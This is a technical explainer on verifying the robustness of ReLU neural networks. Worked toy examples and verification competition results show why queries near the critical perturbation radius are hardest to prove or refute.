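# Why neural network robustness queries are hardest near the critical radius

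## Robustness queries, the critical radius and how verifiers answer them

Changing an image by an amount too small to see can change how a neural network classifies it. A robustness query is the question of whether the network gives every input within a distance ε of a particular input the same classification as that input. Verifiers are programs that answer these queries with a proof or a counterexample. They tend to answer quickly when ε is far below or far above the distance at which the classification first changes, and slowly when ε is close to it.

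In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) found that, on a set of 27 small networks, properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy for almost every solver they tried, while properties with a small margin were significantly harder. They warned that results from such a small set should be generalised with care. To explain this pattern, we need to define the query exactly and describe what a verifier does with it.

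### The query and its two answers

Most of the work on this subject concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden layer computes a weighted sum plus a constant for every neuron, z = Wx + b, and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A neuron is active when its z is zero or more and inactive otherwise. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call these two states the neuron's phases. The ReLU is linear in either phase, so the network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network computes a single linear function plus a constant.

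Distance here means the maximum norm, ‖x − x₀‖∞, which is the largest change in any one coordinate. The ball of radius ε around the reference input x₀ is therefore a box, in which each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

Let y be the correct class of x₀, and suppose the network classifies x₀ correctly. At any input x, the lead of y over a rival class k is f_y(x) − f_k(x), the difference between their scores. The margin at radius ε is the smallest such lead over all rivals and over the whole box:

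m(ε) = min { f_y(x) − f_k(x) : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, k ≠ y }

The network is robust at radius ε exactly when the minimum margin m(ε) is positive. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition. The query is therefore a minimisation problem, but the verifier only has to determine the sign of the minimum. It can do this by proving that the minimum is above zero or by finding one input whose margin is zero or negative.

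The two possible answers are called SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable). These names can mislead because the formula that a verifier receives describes a counterexample, not the property the user hopes to prove. SAT means that a counterexample exists and robustness fails, while UNSAT means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) sets out this convention for the field's annual contest.

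### Why each input has one critical radius

If ε₁ < ε₂, the box of radius ε₁ lies inside the box of radius ε₂, so the minimum margin over the larger box cannot exceed the minimum over the smaller one, and m(ε₂) ≤ m(ε₁). A counterexample at one radius is therefore also a counterexample at every larger radius, and a proof of robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller radius.

At ε = 0 the box holds only x₀, where the margin is positive. As ε grows from there, the answer is UNSAT up to some point and SAT beyond it, and it never switches back. Elsaleh and colleagues define that point as the infimum of the radii at which a violating input exists:

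ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε changes the classification }

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) define the same number from below, as the largest perturbation for which the predicted class provably stays correct. They call it the critical ε. It is also called the robustness radius or critical radius. An input whose class never changes, however large the box, has no finite critical radius.

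Because the scores vary continuously with the input, the margin at ε* is zero and the correct class ties with a rival. Whether a tie counts as robust is a matter of convention. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) accepts ties, while the 2020 version of their work requires a strict lead. The choice ordinarily affects the answer only at ε*.

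The margin m(ε) and the distance ε* − ε both measure how close a query is to the point where the answer changes, the margin in units of the network's scores and the distance in units of the input. They have the same sign away from ties, but a small gap in radius can mean a large margin if the network's scores change steeply and a tiny one if they are nearly flat. Experiments that vary the margin and experiments that vary the radius therefore test the same change of answer on different scales.

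Researchers seldom know ε* exactly, so they bound it from both sides. A radius at which a verifier has proved robustness is a certified lower bound, and one at which someone has found a counterexample is an upper bound, called an attack upper bound here if it comes from a heuristic search. In an example from Bosman and colleagues, a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005 place the critical radius between those two values.

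### How a complete verifier reaches an answer

A complete verifier always returns the right answer, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Incomplete methods are usually faster but may end without a result. In practice, every run has a time limit, so a complete verifier may also end without a result. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes this about branch and bound, the method described below. A query that reaches its limit without an answer is a time-out. In the competition, each problem instance specifies a time limit along with the network and the property.

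α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs mainly on graphics processors, won the 2026 competition. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it usually tries first to refute the property, then to prove it with little computation, and only then starts an exhaustive search.

The verifier first runs an attack, projected gradient descent. The attack takes starting points in the box, moves each a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, projects any point that has left the box back onto it, and repeats. If it finds a point with a margin of zero or less, the query is SAT and the run ends. Otherwise the query remains undecided, because an attack can refute robustness but never prove it. Verifiers vary a good deal in how much effort they put into the attack. Li and colleagues start from a large batch of points, whereas the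 verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* takes ten steps from a single random point.

If the attack fails, the verifier replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler and looser description that gives a lower bound on the margin. For every neuron it computes an interval [l, u] that contains all the values z can take in the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and ReLU(z) = 0. The relaxation introduces no error in either case. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, because the verifier cannot tell whether it is active or inactive. Some neurons are classed as unstable even though they never switch phase in the box, because the computed interval can be wider than the true range.

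For an unstable neuron the verifier traps the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, at (l, 0) and (u, u). Its error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is zero and the line gives −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for an interval from −1 to 1. The slope α of the lower line can be chosen, and α,β-CROWN adjusts it by gradient steps to get a better final bound.

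Once every neuron has a pair of lines, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing ReLUs with lines layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the input that lies below the lead everywhere in the box. It can easily minimise this function by setting each input coordinate to whichever end of its range gives the smaller value. According to Li and colleagues, the whole pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, the answer is UNSAT and the run ends. Otherwise, the network may be vulnerable or the lines may be too loose, and the bound alone is not enough to determine which.

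To resolve that doubt, the verifier uses **branch and bound**. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two subproblems, one with the added condition z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so its relaxation error disappears (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026). The intervals of other neurons may also shrink. The verifier then computes a new bound for each subproblem, closes the subproblem if the bound is positive, and splits it again if not (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). The subproblems form a tree with the original query at its root.

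The search can end in three ways:

- every subproblem has a positive bound, and the answer is UNSAT
- some subproblem yields a real counterexample, and the answer is SAT, whatever remains unexplored
- the time runs out.

Splitting a subproblem rarely lowers the bound. Ren and colleagues recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built on five networks and found that the bound held steady or rose in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a subproblem to one of its children, depending on the network. It remains unclear how many splits a given query will need before all the bounds are positive.

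Some verifiers split the input box instead of the neurons. Li and colleagues do this for control problems, which often have only a few inputs. Image classifiers have hundreds of inputs or more, and Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting works poorly on them, so the verifiers discussed here mostly split neurons.

Branching on neurons must end in principle. Once a subproblem fixes the phase of every ReLU, each ReLU outputs either its input z or 0, so the network's scores are linear functions of the input. The phase conditions and the sides of the box are also linear inequalities in the input. Finding the smallest lead over a given rival class is therefore a linear program, which standard solvers handle exactly and efficiently, with one program for each rival. A network with K ReLUs has at most 2^K combinations of phases, so the search is finite, but 2^K is far too many to enumerate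 for all but very small networks.

The same structure shows up if one writes the query as a mixed-integer program, as Bunel and colleagues do and as α,β-CROWN does for smaller networks. Each unstable ReLU with output v gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ, v ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces v = z, and setting δ = 0 forces v = 0. Once every δ has a value, only linear constraints remain, so the hard part is choosing the phases.

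Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. This worst-case result is not enough to determine which radii are hard, because for a given network and reference input, the queries at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 have the same neurons and constraints except for the size of the input box.

### An example with a known critical radius

A small network, invented here as an illustration and not trained on any data, makes these quantities easy to calculate. It has k inputs, the reference input is the origin, and there are two classes. The lead of the correct class is

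f(x) = c − (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_k|), with c > 0

This is a ReLU network because |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i). It needs one hidden layer of 2k neurons, each with output weight −1, and a constant c. Bunel and colleagues use a similar network as their running example, with two inputs and two ReLUs that together compute −|x₁ + x₂|.

Within the box of radius ε, no |x_i| exceeds ε, so the sum is at most kε. It reaches kε at the corners, where every coordinate is either ε or −ε. The margin is therefore

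m(ε) = c − kε

and it reaches zero at ε* = c/k. With ten inputs and c = 1, the critical radius is 0.1. At ε = 0.08 the margin is 0.2 and the network is robust. At ε = 0.12 the margin is −0.2 and every corner of the box is a counterexample.

All 2k neurons are unstable at every positive radius because each neuron's z ranges from −ε to ε. Fixing the sign of every input fixes all the phases and makes f linear. The minimum of this linear function is again c − kε, at the corner with those signs. There are 2^k such sign patterns, and they all have the same margin.

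How much work a proof takes depends on the bound the verifier uses. A verifier that uses only the interval of each ReLU's output, [0, ε], must allow each pair of ReLUs to sum to as much as 2ε, although the two can never be positive together. Its lower bound on the margin is c − 2kε, which is positive only when ε is below c/(2k), half the critical radius. From c/(2k) up to c/k, the network is robust, but this verifier has to branch to prove it. With the straight-line relaxation, the upper lines for a pair are (x_i + ε)/2 and (−x_i + ε)/2, which sum to ε, so the bound equals the true margin and a single pass proves robustness at every radius below c/k. The bound is exact here because the example is symmetric. In general, as Li and colleagues note, the linear bound can be noticeably lower than the function it bounds, and the verifier cannot prove some true properties until it branches.

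## How proofs of robustness get longer as the radius approaches the critical value

A verifier can prove robustness in one pass only if its lower bound on the margin is positive. The bound is below the true margin by the relaxation error, so the pass succeeds when the error is smaller than the margin. As ε rises towards ε*, the margin falls to zero, while the error usually grows because a larger box widens the intervals from which the verifier builds its relaxation. From the radius where the error equals the margin up to ε*, the verifier has to split the query.

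### How the error grows with the radius

The tightest convex relaxation of a single unstable ReLU combines the upper line from the previous section with two lower limits, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Together they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers used this triangle in the 2017 verifier Planet. Bunel and colleagues point out that it is tighter than the relaxation in Reluplex, also from 2017, which has a flat upper limit, ReLU(z) ≤ u.

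The triangle's largest error, −ul/(u − l), doubles if l and u both double. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the dependence on ε is easy to work out. Let z₀ be the neuron's input value at x₀, and let s be the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Over the box, z runs from z₀ − sε to z₀ + sε, so the neuron is stable as long as sε ≤ |z₀|. Beyond that radius its largest error is

−ul/(u − l) = sε/2 − z₀²/(2sε)

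This error starts at zero and approaches the line sε/2 as ε grows. With z₀ = 1 and s = 10, for example, the neuron is stable up to ε = 0.1, and its largest error is 0.75 at ε = 0.2 and 1.875 at ε = 0.4. A larger radius therefore makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each unstable neuron. In deeper layers, the verifier computes the intervals from layers it has already relaxed, so the intervals tend to widen faster and don't follow such a simple formula.

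The neurons' errors reach the output through the backward pass. Bunel and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bound, taken from Wong and Kolter (2018). For each unstable neuron that can lower the lead, the formula subtracts the neuron's largest error multiplied by the strength of its effect on the output. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*. The total error of the triangle relaxation is at most the sum of these weighted terms if the relaxed and true problems share a worst input. They expect this condition to hold approximately in practice, and give a looser limit for when it does not.

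Both results concern the worst case. The actual error can be far below the sum, and no theorem guarantees that it rises with every increase in ε. The triangle over a smaller interval lies inside the triangle over a larger one, so if the intervals widen with ε, the bound cannot rise as ε grows. For a given network, input and relaxation, a single pass is therefore enough up to one radius, ε₀, which cannot exceed ε*.

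Many queries can fall between ε₀ and ε*. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) tested a network trained on attacked inputs, measuring distance in the Euclidean norm. An attack at a fixed radius left 77.4% of the test inputs correctly classified, so at most 77.4% were robust. Methods based on the linear relaxation alone proved robustness for 20.9%. The version of α,β-CROWN available at the time, which adds branching, reached 67.2% before it ran out of time. Chiu and Zhang's own relaxation, which also constrains products of neuron values, reached 76.2%. So for at least 55% of the test inputs, the network was robust at the chosen radius but the linear relaxation could not prove it. For at least 9%, the tighter relaxation proved robustness where α,β-CROWN had not.

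### The size of the tree in the ten-input example

The ten-input example from the previous section shows how a shortfall in the bound leads to a search tree. The example's margin is c − 10ε. At the root, the verifier with interval bounds has an error of 10ε because it allows each |x_i| to reach 2ε instead of ε.

Suppose the verifier splits on ReLU(x₁). In the subproblem with x₁ ≥ 0, this neuron outputs x₁ and its partner ReLU(−x₁) outputs zero, so together they contribute at most ε. The subproblem with x₁ < 0 is the mirror image. The bound rises by ε in both. After splits on j of the k coordinates, the bound is c − (2k − j)ε, and the verifier can close the subproblem if

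(2k − j)ε < c

All subproblems at the same depth have the same bound, so the finished tree has 2^j leaves, where j is the smallest number of splits that satisfies this condition. With k = 10 and c = 1, the numbers are:

| ε/ε* | Margin | Error at the root | Splits on each path | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 8 | 256 |
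| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 512 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 10 | 1,024 |

At 0.8ε*, for instance, the error exceeds the margin by 0.6 and each split removes 0.08, so every path needs eight splits. This excess grows gradually with ε, but each additional split on every path doubles the number of leaves. Reordering the splits would not help, because every leaf must fix the signs of at least j inputs and all the inputs are alike.

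The number of leaves stops rising at 10/11 of the critical radius, about 0.91ε*, where the verifier first needs to split on all ten inputs. From there to ε*, the tree has 1,024 leaves however small the margin is. The number of inputs matters more. At 0.8ε*, a proof for the same kind of network needs 65,536 leaves with 20 inputs and 2⁷⁶, or about 7.6 × 10²², with 100.

### How the relaxation changes the tree

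The triangle relaxation, like the straight-line relaxation of the previous section, proves the ten-input network robust in a single pass at every radius below ε*. Each of the 20 neurons has l = −ε and u = ε, so its largest error is ε/2, and the sum over all of them is 10ε, the same as the error of the interval bound. The proof still succeeds because the lead is lowest at the corners of the box, where every neuron's input is either ε or −ε. The upper line meets the ReLU at both of those points, and the relaxation's errors elsewhere do not prevent the proof. The rise from 1 leaf to 1,024 therefore depends on the verifier as well as on the query.

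A slightly different network, also invented for illustration, defeats the triangle relaxation too. It has ten pairs of inputs (a, b), again with the origin as the reference input, and the lead of the correct class is c minus the sum, over all ten pairs, of

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

For one pair this sum is at most 2ε, so the critical radius is c/20. The upper lines for the two neurons are (a + b + 2ε)/2 and (a − b + 2ε)/2. Their sum, a + 2ε, can be as large as 3ε. The bound at the root is c − 30ε, so it is positive only when ε is less than two thirds of the critical radius.

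To remove the error from one pair, the verifier splits on ReLU(a + b). If that neuron is inactive, the bound for the pair is already exact. If it is active, the bound is still 3ε and the verifier must also split on ReLU(a − b). Each pair thus produces three subproblems. The verifier must split enough pairs, j, that (30 − j)ε < c, which gives a tree with 3^j leaves. The tree has 1 leaf at 0.6ε*, 81 at 0.75ε*, 6,561 at 0.9ε* and 59,049 at 0.99ε*.

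A relaxation that considered the two neurons of a pair together could include the fact that their sum never exceeds 2ε, and one pass would again be enough. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) both develop such multi-neuron relaxations. Tighter relaxations move ε₀ closer to ε*, but they usually take longer to compute, and a verifier has to do that extra work at every subproblem. Bunel and colleagues describe the same trade-off for recomputing the intervals after each split. Recomputing tightens the relaxation, but updating every layer can take so long that updating only some of them is better. The number of leaves is therefore only a rough guide to running time when two verifiers use different relaxations, though it is a good guide for a single verifier. *Complete Verification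 via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* treats the number of subproblems as a close approximation to the total time spent on bounds.

### How much each split helps

The order of splits matters in trained networks because their neurons differ. Anderson and colleagues showed that splitting on a neuron removes only that neuron's term from their limit on the error. They recommend splitting on the neuron with the largest term, so later splits reduce the limit by less. Near ε*, a verifier that follows this rule may have to remove almost all of the error, and it would then need the splits that help least. This follows from their limit for one hidden layer, and the actual bound may behave differently. They also proved that splitting never loosens the triangle bound in such a network, though it may leave the bound unchanged.

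*Learning to Split* (2025) uses a toy network to show why the choice of neuron to split on matters. Splitting on one neuron produces a subproblem whose constraints contradict the condition for a counterexample, so the verifier closes that branch at once. Splitting on another shows only which of two inputs is larger, which closes neither branch. A split can also settle other neurons. If the new intervals show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, the verifier never has to branch on it. This happens at every split in the ten-input example, so its 20 neurons produce at most 2¹⁰ leaves rather than 2²⁰.

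Anderson and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find the set of k first-layer neurons whose splitting tightens the bound most. Verifiers therefore choose splits with heuristics, and the trees they build can be much larger than necessary.

### The cluster problem in global optimisation

Researchers in global optimisation studied a similar difficulty long before anyone verified neural networks. Their algorithms look for the minimum of a function of n variables to within a tolerance τ. They divide the domain into boxes, compute a lower bound for each, and discard a box when its bound exceeds the best value found so far. A crude bound is enough to discard boxes far from the minimum, but close to it the function's values are barely above the minimum, so the algorithm must cut the boxes very small before it can discard them. Du and Kearfott named this difficulty the cluster problem in 1994.

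In *The cluster problem revisited*, Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013) later refined the estimate of how many boxes remain, which depends on how quickly the bound improves as boxes shrink. A bound has order β if its error on a box of width w is at most K·w^β for a constant K. To bring the error down to τ, the width has to be about (τ/K)^(1/β). Near a smooth minimum, the function rises with the square of the distance, so the region where its values are within τ of the minimum has a radius proportional to √τ. Dividing this radius by the box width and raising the result to the power n gives a count proportional to τ^(n/2 − n/β).

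With a bound of order one, the number of boxes grows as (1/τ)^(n/2), so in ten dimensions, a tolerance τ four times smaller requires about a thousand times as many boxes. With a bound of order two, the number no longer depends on τ, but it still depends on the constant K. Wechsung and colleagues compare K with λ, the smallest curvature of the function at its minimum. A single box covers the region if K is at most λ/8, but their estimate of the number of boxes grows exponentially with n if K is above 9λ/4.

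*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) states that the total amount of computation is generally polynomial in 1/τ for methods of order one and proportional to log(1/τ) for methods of order two.

### What carries over to ReLU networks

The same rule for discarding boxes applies to verification. Bunel and colleagues turn the optimisation algorithm into a verifier by initialising the best value found so far to zero, so that it can discard any subproblem with a positive lower bound. The lead equals the margin at the minimiser, so the verifier can discard a box containing that point only if the bound's error there is smaller than the margin. The margin thus replaces the tolerance τ, and a radius close to ε* corresponds to a very strict tolerance. This correspondence is inferred from the two algorithms and is not a published theorem about networks.

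The concept of a bound's order also applies to neural networks. If a box contains points on both sides of a neuron's switching point, l, u and the error −ul/(u − l) all shrink in proportion to the width of the box, so the triangle relaxation is of order one there. Under the smooth analysis, this would make verification impractical for images, since n is the number of pixels.

The smoothness assumption does not hold for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. A smooth function flattens out at an interior minimum, which is why so many nearby boxes have values close to it, but a ReLU network's lowest lead often lies on the boundary of the input box. In *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, Kannan and Barton (2017) analysed functions that rise from their minimiser at a rate of at least L in every permitted direction, including functions with no derivative there. The region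 with values within τ of the minimum then has a radius of at most 2τ/L. With a bound of order one, the box width is τ/K, so the ratio of this maximum radius to the box width does not depend on τ, and neither does the number of boxes. Kannan and Barton report that Goldsztejn and colleagues had observed this scaling in experiments.

A ReLU network satisfies the condition whenever its lead has a single, isolated minimiser in the box. If the lead failed to rise in some direction, it would be constant for a short distance, and the neighbouring points would be minimisers too. When the condition holds, the cluster of boxes around the minimiser stays the same size as the margin shrinks, although that size can still be exponential in the number of inputs. The condition fails if the lead is lowest along a whole edge or face. This happens in the network with paired inputs, where the two neurons add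 up to 2ε for every value of b when a = ε.

A verifier can also split that network's input box without ever fixing a neuron's phase. With a single pair, the margin is c − 2ε. The neuron ReLU(a − b) switches along the line a = b, which runs into the corner a = b = ε, so the neuron is unstable in the sub-box of width w at that corner, however small w is. The triangle relaxation has an error of w/2 there, so the verifier can close the sub-box only when w is less than twice the margin. Each time the margin halves, the verifier has to halve both sides of the sub-box once more. The proof therefore grows without limit as ε approaches ε*, though slowly in this example.

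### Why splitting on neurons limits the tree

Splitting on neurons avoids this endless subdivision. In the same example, the verifier splits on ReLU(a + b) and, where necessary, on ReLU(a − b), and the bound is exact on all three resulting subproblems at every radius. Anderson and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the relaxation error is zero if the verifier divides the input region along the switching points of all the neurons. They note that the idea extends to deeper networks. A network with K ReLUs therefore needs at most 2^K leaves, however thin the margin, as long as the verifier solves each leaf's linear program exactly.

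The smallest possible tree also cannot shrink as ε rises towards ε*. If a set of splits proves robustness at one radius, the same splits prove it at any smaller radius, because every interval in every subproblem is the same or narrower and so every bound is at least as high. This argument assumes a relaxation that tightens as the intervals shrink, such as the triangle relaxation with intervals that the verifier recomputes for each radius. A heuristic may not find the smallest tree, so it can still build a larger tree at a smaller radius.

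The size of the shortest tree never falls as ε rises and cannot exceed 2^K leaves, so it must become constant somewhere below ε*. Measured by the shortest tree, hardness on the robust side of the peak therefore rises and then reaches a plateau. In the ten-input example, the plateau begins at about 0.91ε*. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, the plateau could be so high that no verifier reaches it within a time limit. Measured running times would then appear to climb until they hit the time limit.

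### The length of a written proof

Some verifiers save the finished search tree as a proof that a separate program can check. One is a version of Marabou, a verifier that combines case splitting with linear programming. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the format. The proof tree has the same splits as the search tree, and each leaf lists coefficients that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, such as a variable whose lower bound is above its upper bound. The checker only has to do the arithmetic at each leaf and confirm that the splits cover all cases.

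The size of a robustness proof depends heavily on the number of splits and can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). A SAT answer needs no proof tree, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once.

A recorded proof is often longer than it needs to be. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed facts the verifier had learned during its search but that the final proof did not use. Their best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Even an 82% reduction in size is less than a factor of six, and in the ten-input example the tree grows by more than that between 0.6ε* and 0.8ε*.

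Little is known about how long the shortest proof must be for a trained network. The lower bounds in the two invented examples hold only for particular relaxations, and a tighter relaxation removes the need for a tree in both. Mathematicians have proved that certain random logical formulas have only exponentially long proofs in some proof systems, but there appears to be no comparable theorem relating the tree size of a ReLU network to its radius or margin. For trained networks, the claim that proofs lengthen near ε* therefore rests on the argument from margin and relaxation error, and on measurements of running time.

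## Why violated properties are usually settled quickly, and when they are not

Above the critical radius ε*, a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one input that changes the classification, whereas below ε* it has to account for every input in the box. Most violated queries are therefore quick to answer. Just above ε*, however, finding a counterexample can take as much search as a proof of robustness.

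### What one counterexample settles

Checking a counterexample takes a single run of the network, while a proof of robustness can be exponentially long. Complexity theory describes this contrast with the classes NP and coNP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The question "does the box contain a counterexample?" is in NP because the counterexample is the proof. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that this question is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers whose inputs have a fixed number of bits, as images do, so the opposite question, whether the network is robust, is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, then no proof format gives every robust query a short proof.

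This result is about the length of proofs and does not imply that counterexamples are easy to find. Suppose a program could find a counterexample to every violated query within a known polynomial time limit. If it found nothing within that limit, the network would have to be robust. The program would therefore decide every query in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Unless P equals NP, every program is slow on some violated queries too.

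Marro and Lombardi focus mainly on a different asymmetry, between attacking a network and training a robust one. Robust training requires deciding whether there are weights for which every input in the box keeps its class. They proved that this problem is complete for Σ₂P, a class most researchers believe is strictly harder than NP. They also describe a defence that attacks each input when the classifier is used. This reverses the asymmetry, because running the defence is NP-hard while defeating it with larger perturbations is Σ₂P-hard.

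All these results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to compute logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi chose them without considering how likely such networks are in practice. They conjecture that the gap between attacking and robust training matters in practice but leave the average case open. The theorems therefore do not establish whether a typical violated query on a trained network is easier than a typical robust one.

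When two verifiers disagree in the annual verification competition, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers run the network on the tool's counterexample and accept the answer if the output confirms it. They have no such check for a claim of robustness (an UNSAT answer). In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still listed mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal.

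### How a gradient attack finds a counterexample

Projected gradient descent, the attack that α,β-CROWN runs first, starts at a random point in the box and moves it in small steps to lower the lead. Before each step, it runs the network forward to get the lead and backward to get the gradient, the rate at which the lead changes with each input coordinate. It then moves every coordinate by the same amount η, up or down, in the direction that the gradient's sign indicates will lower the lead, and returns any coordinate that has left the box to the nearest end of its range. It ignores the gradient's size because the maximum norm limits each coordinate separately, so there is no reason to move one coordinate less than another. If it finds no counterexample after a set number of steps, it starts again from another random point.

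The ten-input example shows how much the gradient helps. Its lead is c minus the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, and its critical radius is c/10. For radii up to about 1.11ε*, counterexamples make up the following fraction of the box, with k = 10:

(k(1 − ε*/ε))^k / k!

The formula has more terms at larger radii. The table gives the fraction at several radii, along with the average number of random points needed to find a counterexample.

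| ε/ε* | Fraction of the box | Random points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.034 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 million |
| 1.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

At 1.01ε*, a program that tests a million random points per second would need more than 1,200 years on average to find a counterexample. A gradient attack with step size η = ε/4 needs at most four steps. The lead falls as any input moves away from zero, so each step pushes every coordinate outwards until the point reaches a corner of the box, and every corner is a counterexample. The attack works equally well at any radius above ε*, but it needs a random start. At the reference input, every ReLU is exactly at its bend, where most software sets the slope to zero, so an attack that started there would not move.

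The competition results suggest that gradients also help find counterexamples in trained networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier NNV begins by testing a fixed number of sampled inputs. On the 2026 CIFAR-100 image classification benchmark, NNV found 12 counterexamples, while a simple tool that uses projected gradient descent found 33. The tools differ in other ways, so the gradient may not explain the whole gap.

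### When gradients lead to the wrong corner

A small change to the ten-input network makes the attack unreliable. In this version, also invented for illustration, negative inputs count for slightly less. The lead is c minus the sum, over all ten inputs, of

ReLU(x_i) + 0.9 ReLU(−x_i)

The critical radius is still c/10, but at that radius the lead reaches zero only at the corner where every input equals ε. The attack still pushes every input away from zero, so it ends at the corner whose signs match those of its starting point. If j of those signs are negative, the lead there is c − (10 − 0.1j)ε. Just above the critical radius, the lead is still positive at most corners, and each of these is a local minimum where the attack gets stuck.

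| ε/ε* | Corners that are counterexamples | Random starts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 of 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1.03 | 56 | 18 |
| 1.05 | 386 | 2.7 |
| 1.08 | 968 | 1.1 |
| 1.12 | 1,024 | 1 |

The attack's success depends on the fraction of starting points that lead downhill to a counterexample. This fraction can fall sharply as the radius approaches ε* from above or as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs instead of ten, and a critical radius of c/100, it is only about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ at 1.01ε*.

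Marro and Lombardi note that trained classifiers can have many local optima too. Their experiments give some idea of how far above ε* attacks become reliable. They ran seven attacks on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For each input, they compared the closest counterexample from any of the attacks with the exact distance to the nearest change of class. The attacks overestimated this distance by an average of 2.04% to 4.65%, depending on the setting. The range of radii at which the property is violated but no attack had found a close enough counterexample was therefore only a few per cent wide on average. The networks had to be small enough for an exact solver, and the range could be wider for larger ones.

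### Counts and times in the 2026 competition

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, runs a projected gradient descent attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. It never branches, and it ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Comparing its violated and proved answers with those of the winner, α,β-CROWN, gives a rough measure of how many queries need more than an attack and linear bounds.

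SuperSimple solved at least one query on 16 of the 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track. On those 16, it found 93% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007 versus 1,087), but only 34% as many proofs (544 versus 1,607). The table shows some of the benchmarks, with SuperSimple's count before the winner's.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
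| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 35 / 38 | 0 / 139 |
| Challenging Certified Training (photographs) | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 34 / 50 | 31 / 50 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 0 / 6 | 17 / 62 |

The choice of queries affects these totals. Well over half of the counterexamples come from safeNLP, and without it SuperSimple's share of the counterexamples falls to 81%, compared with 32% of the proofs. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet exclude queries that a single pass of linear bounds could prove, which helps explain the zeros. The gap between counterexamples and proofs is still large on most of the benchmarks.

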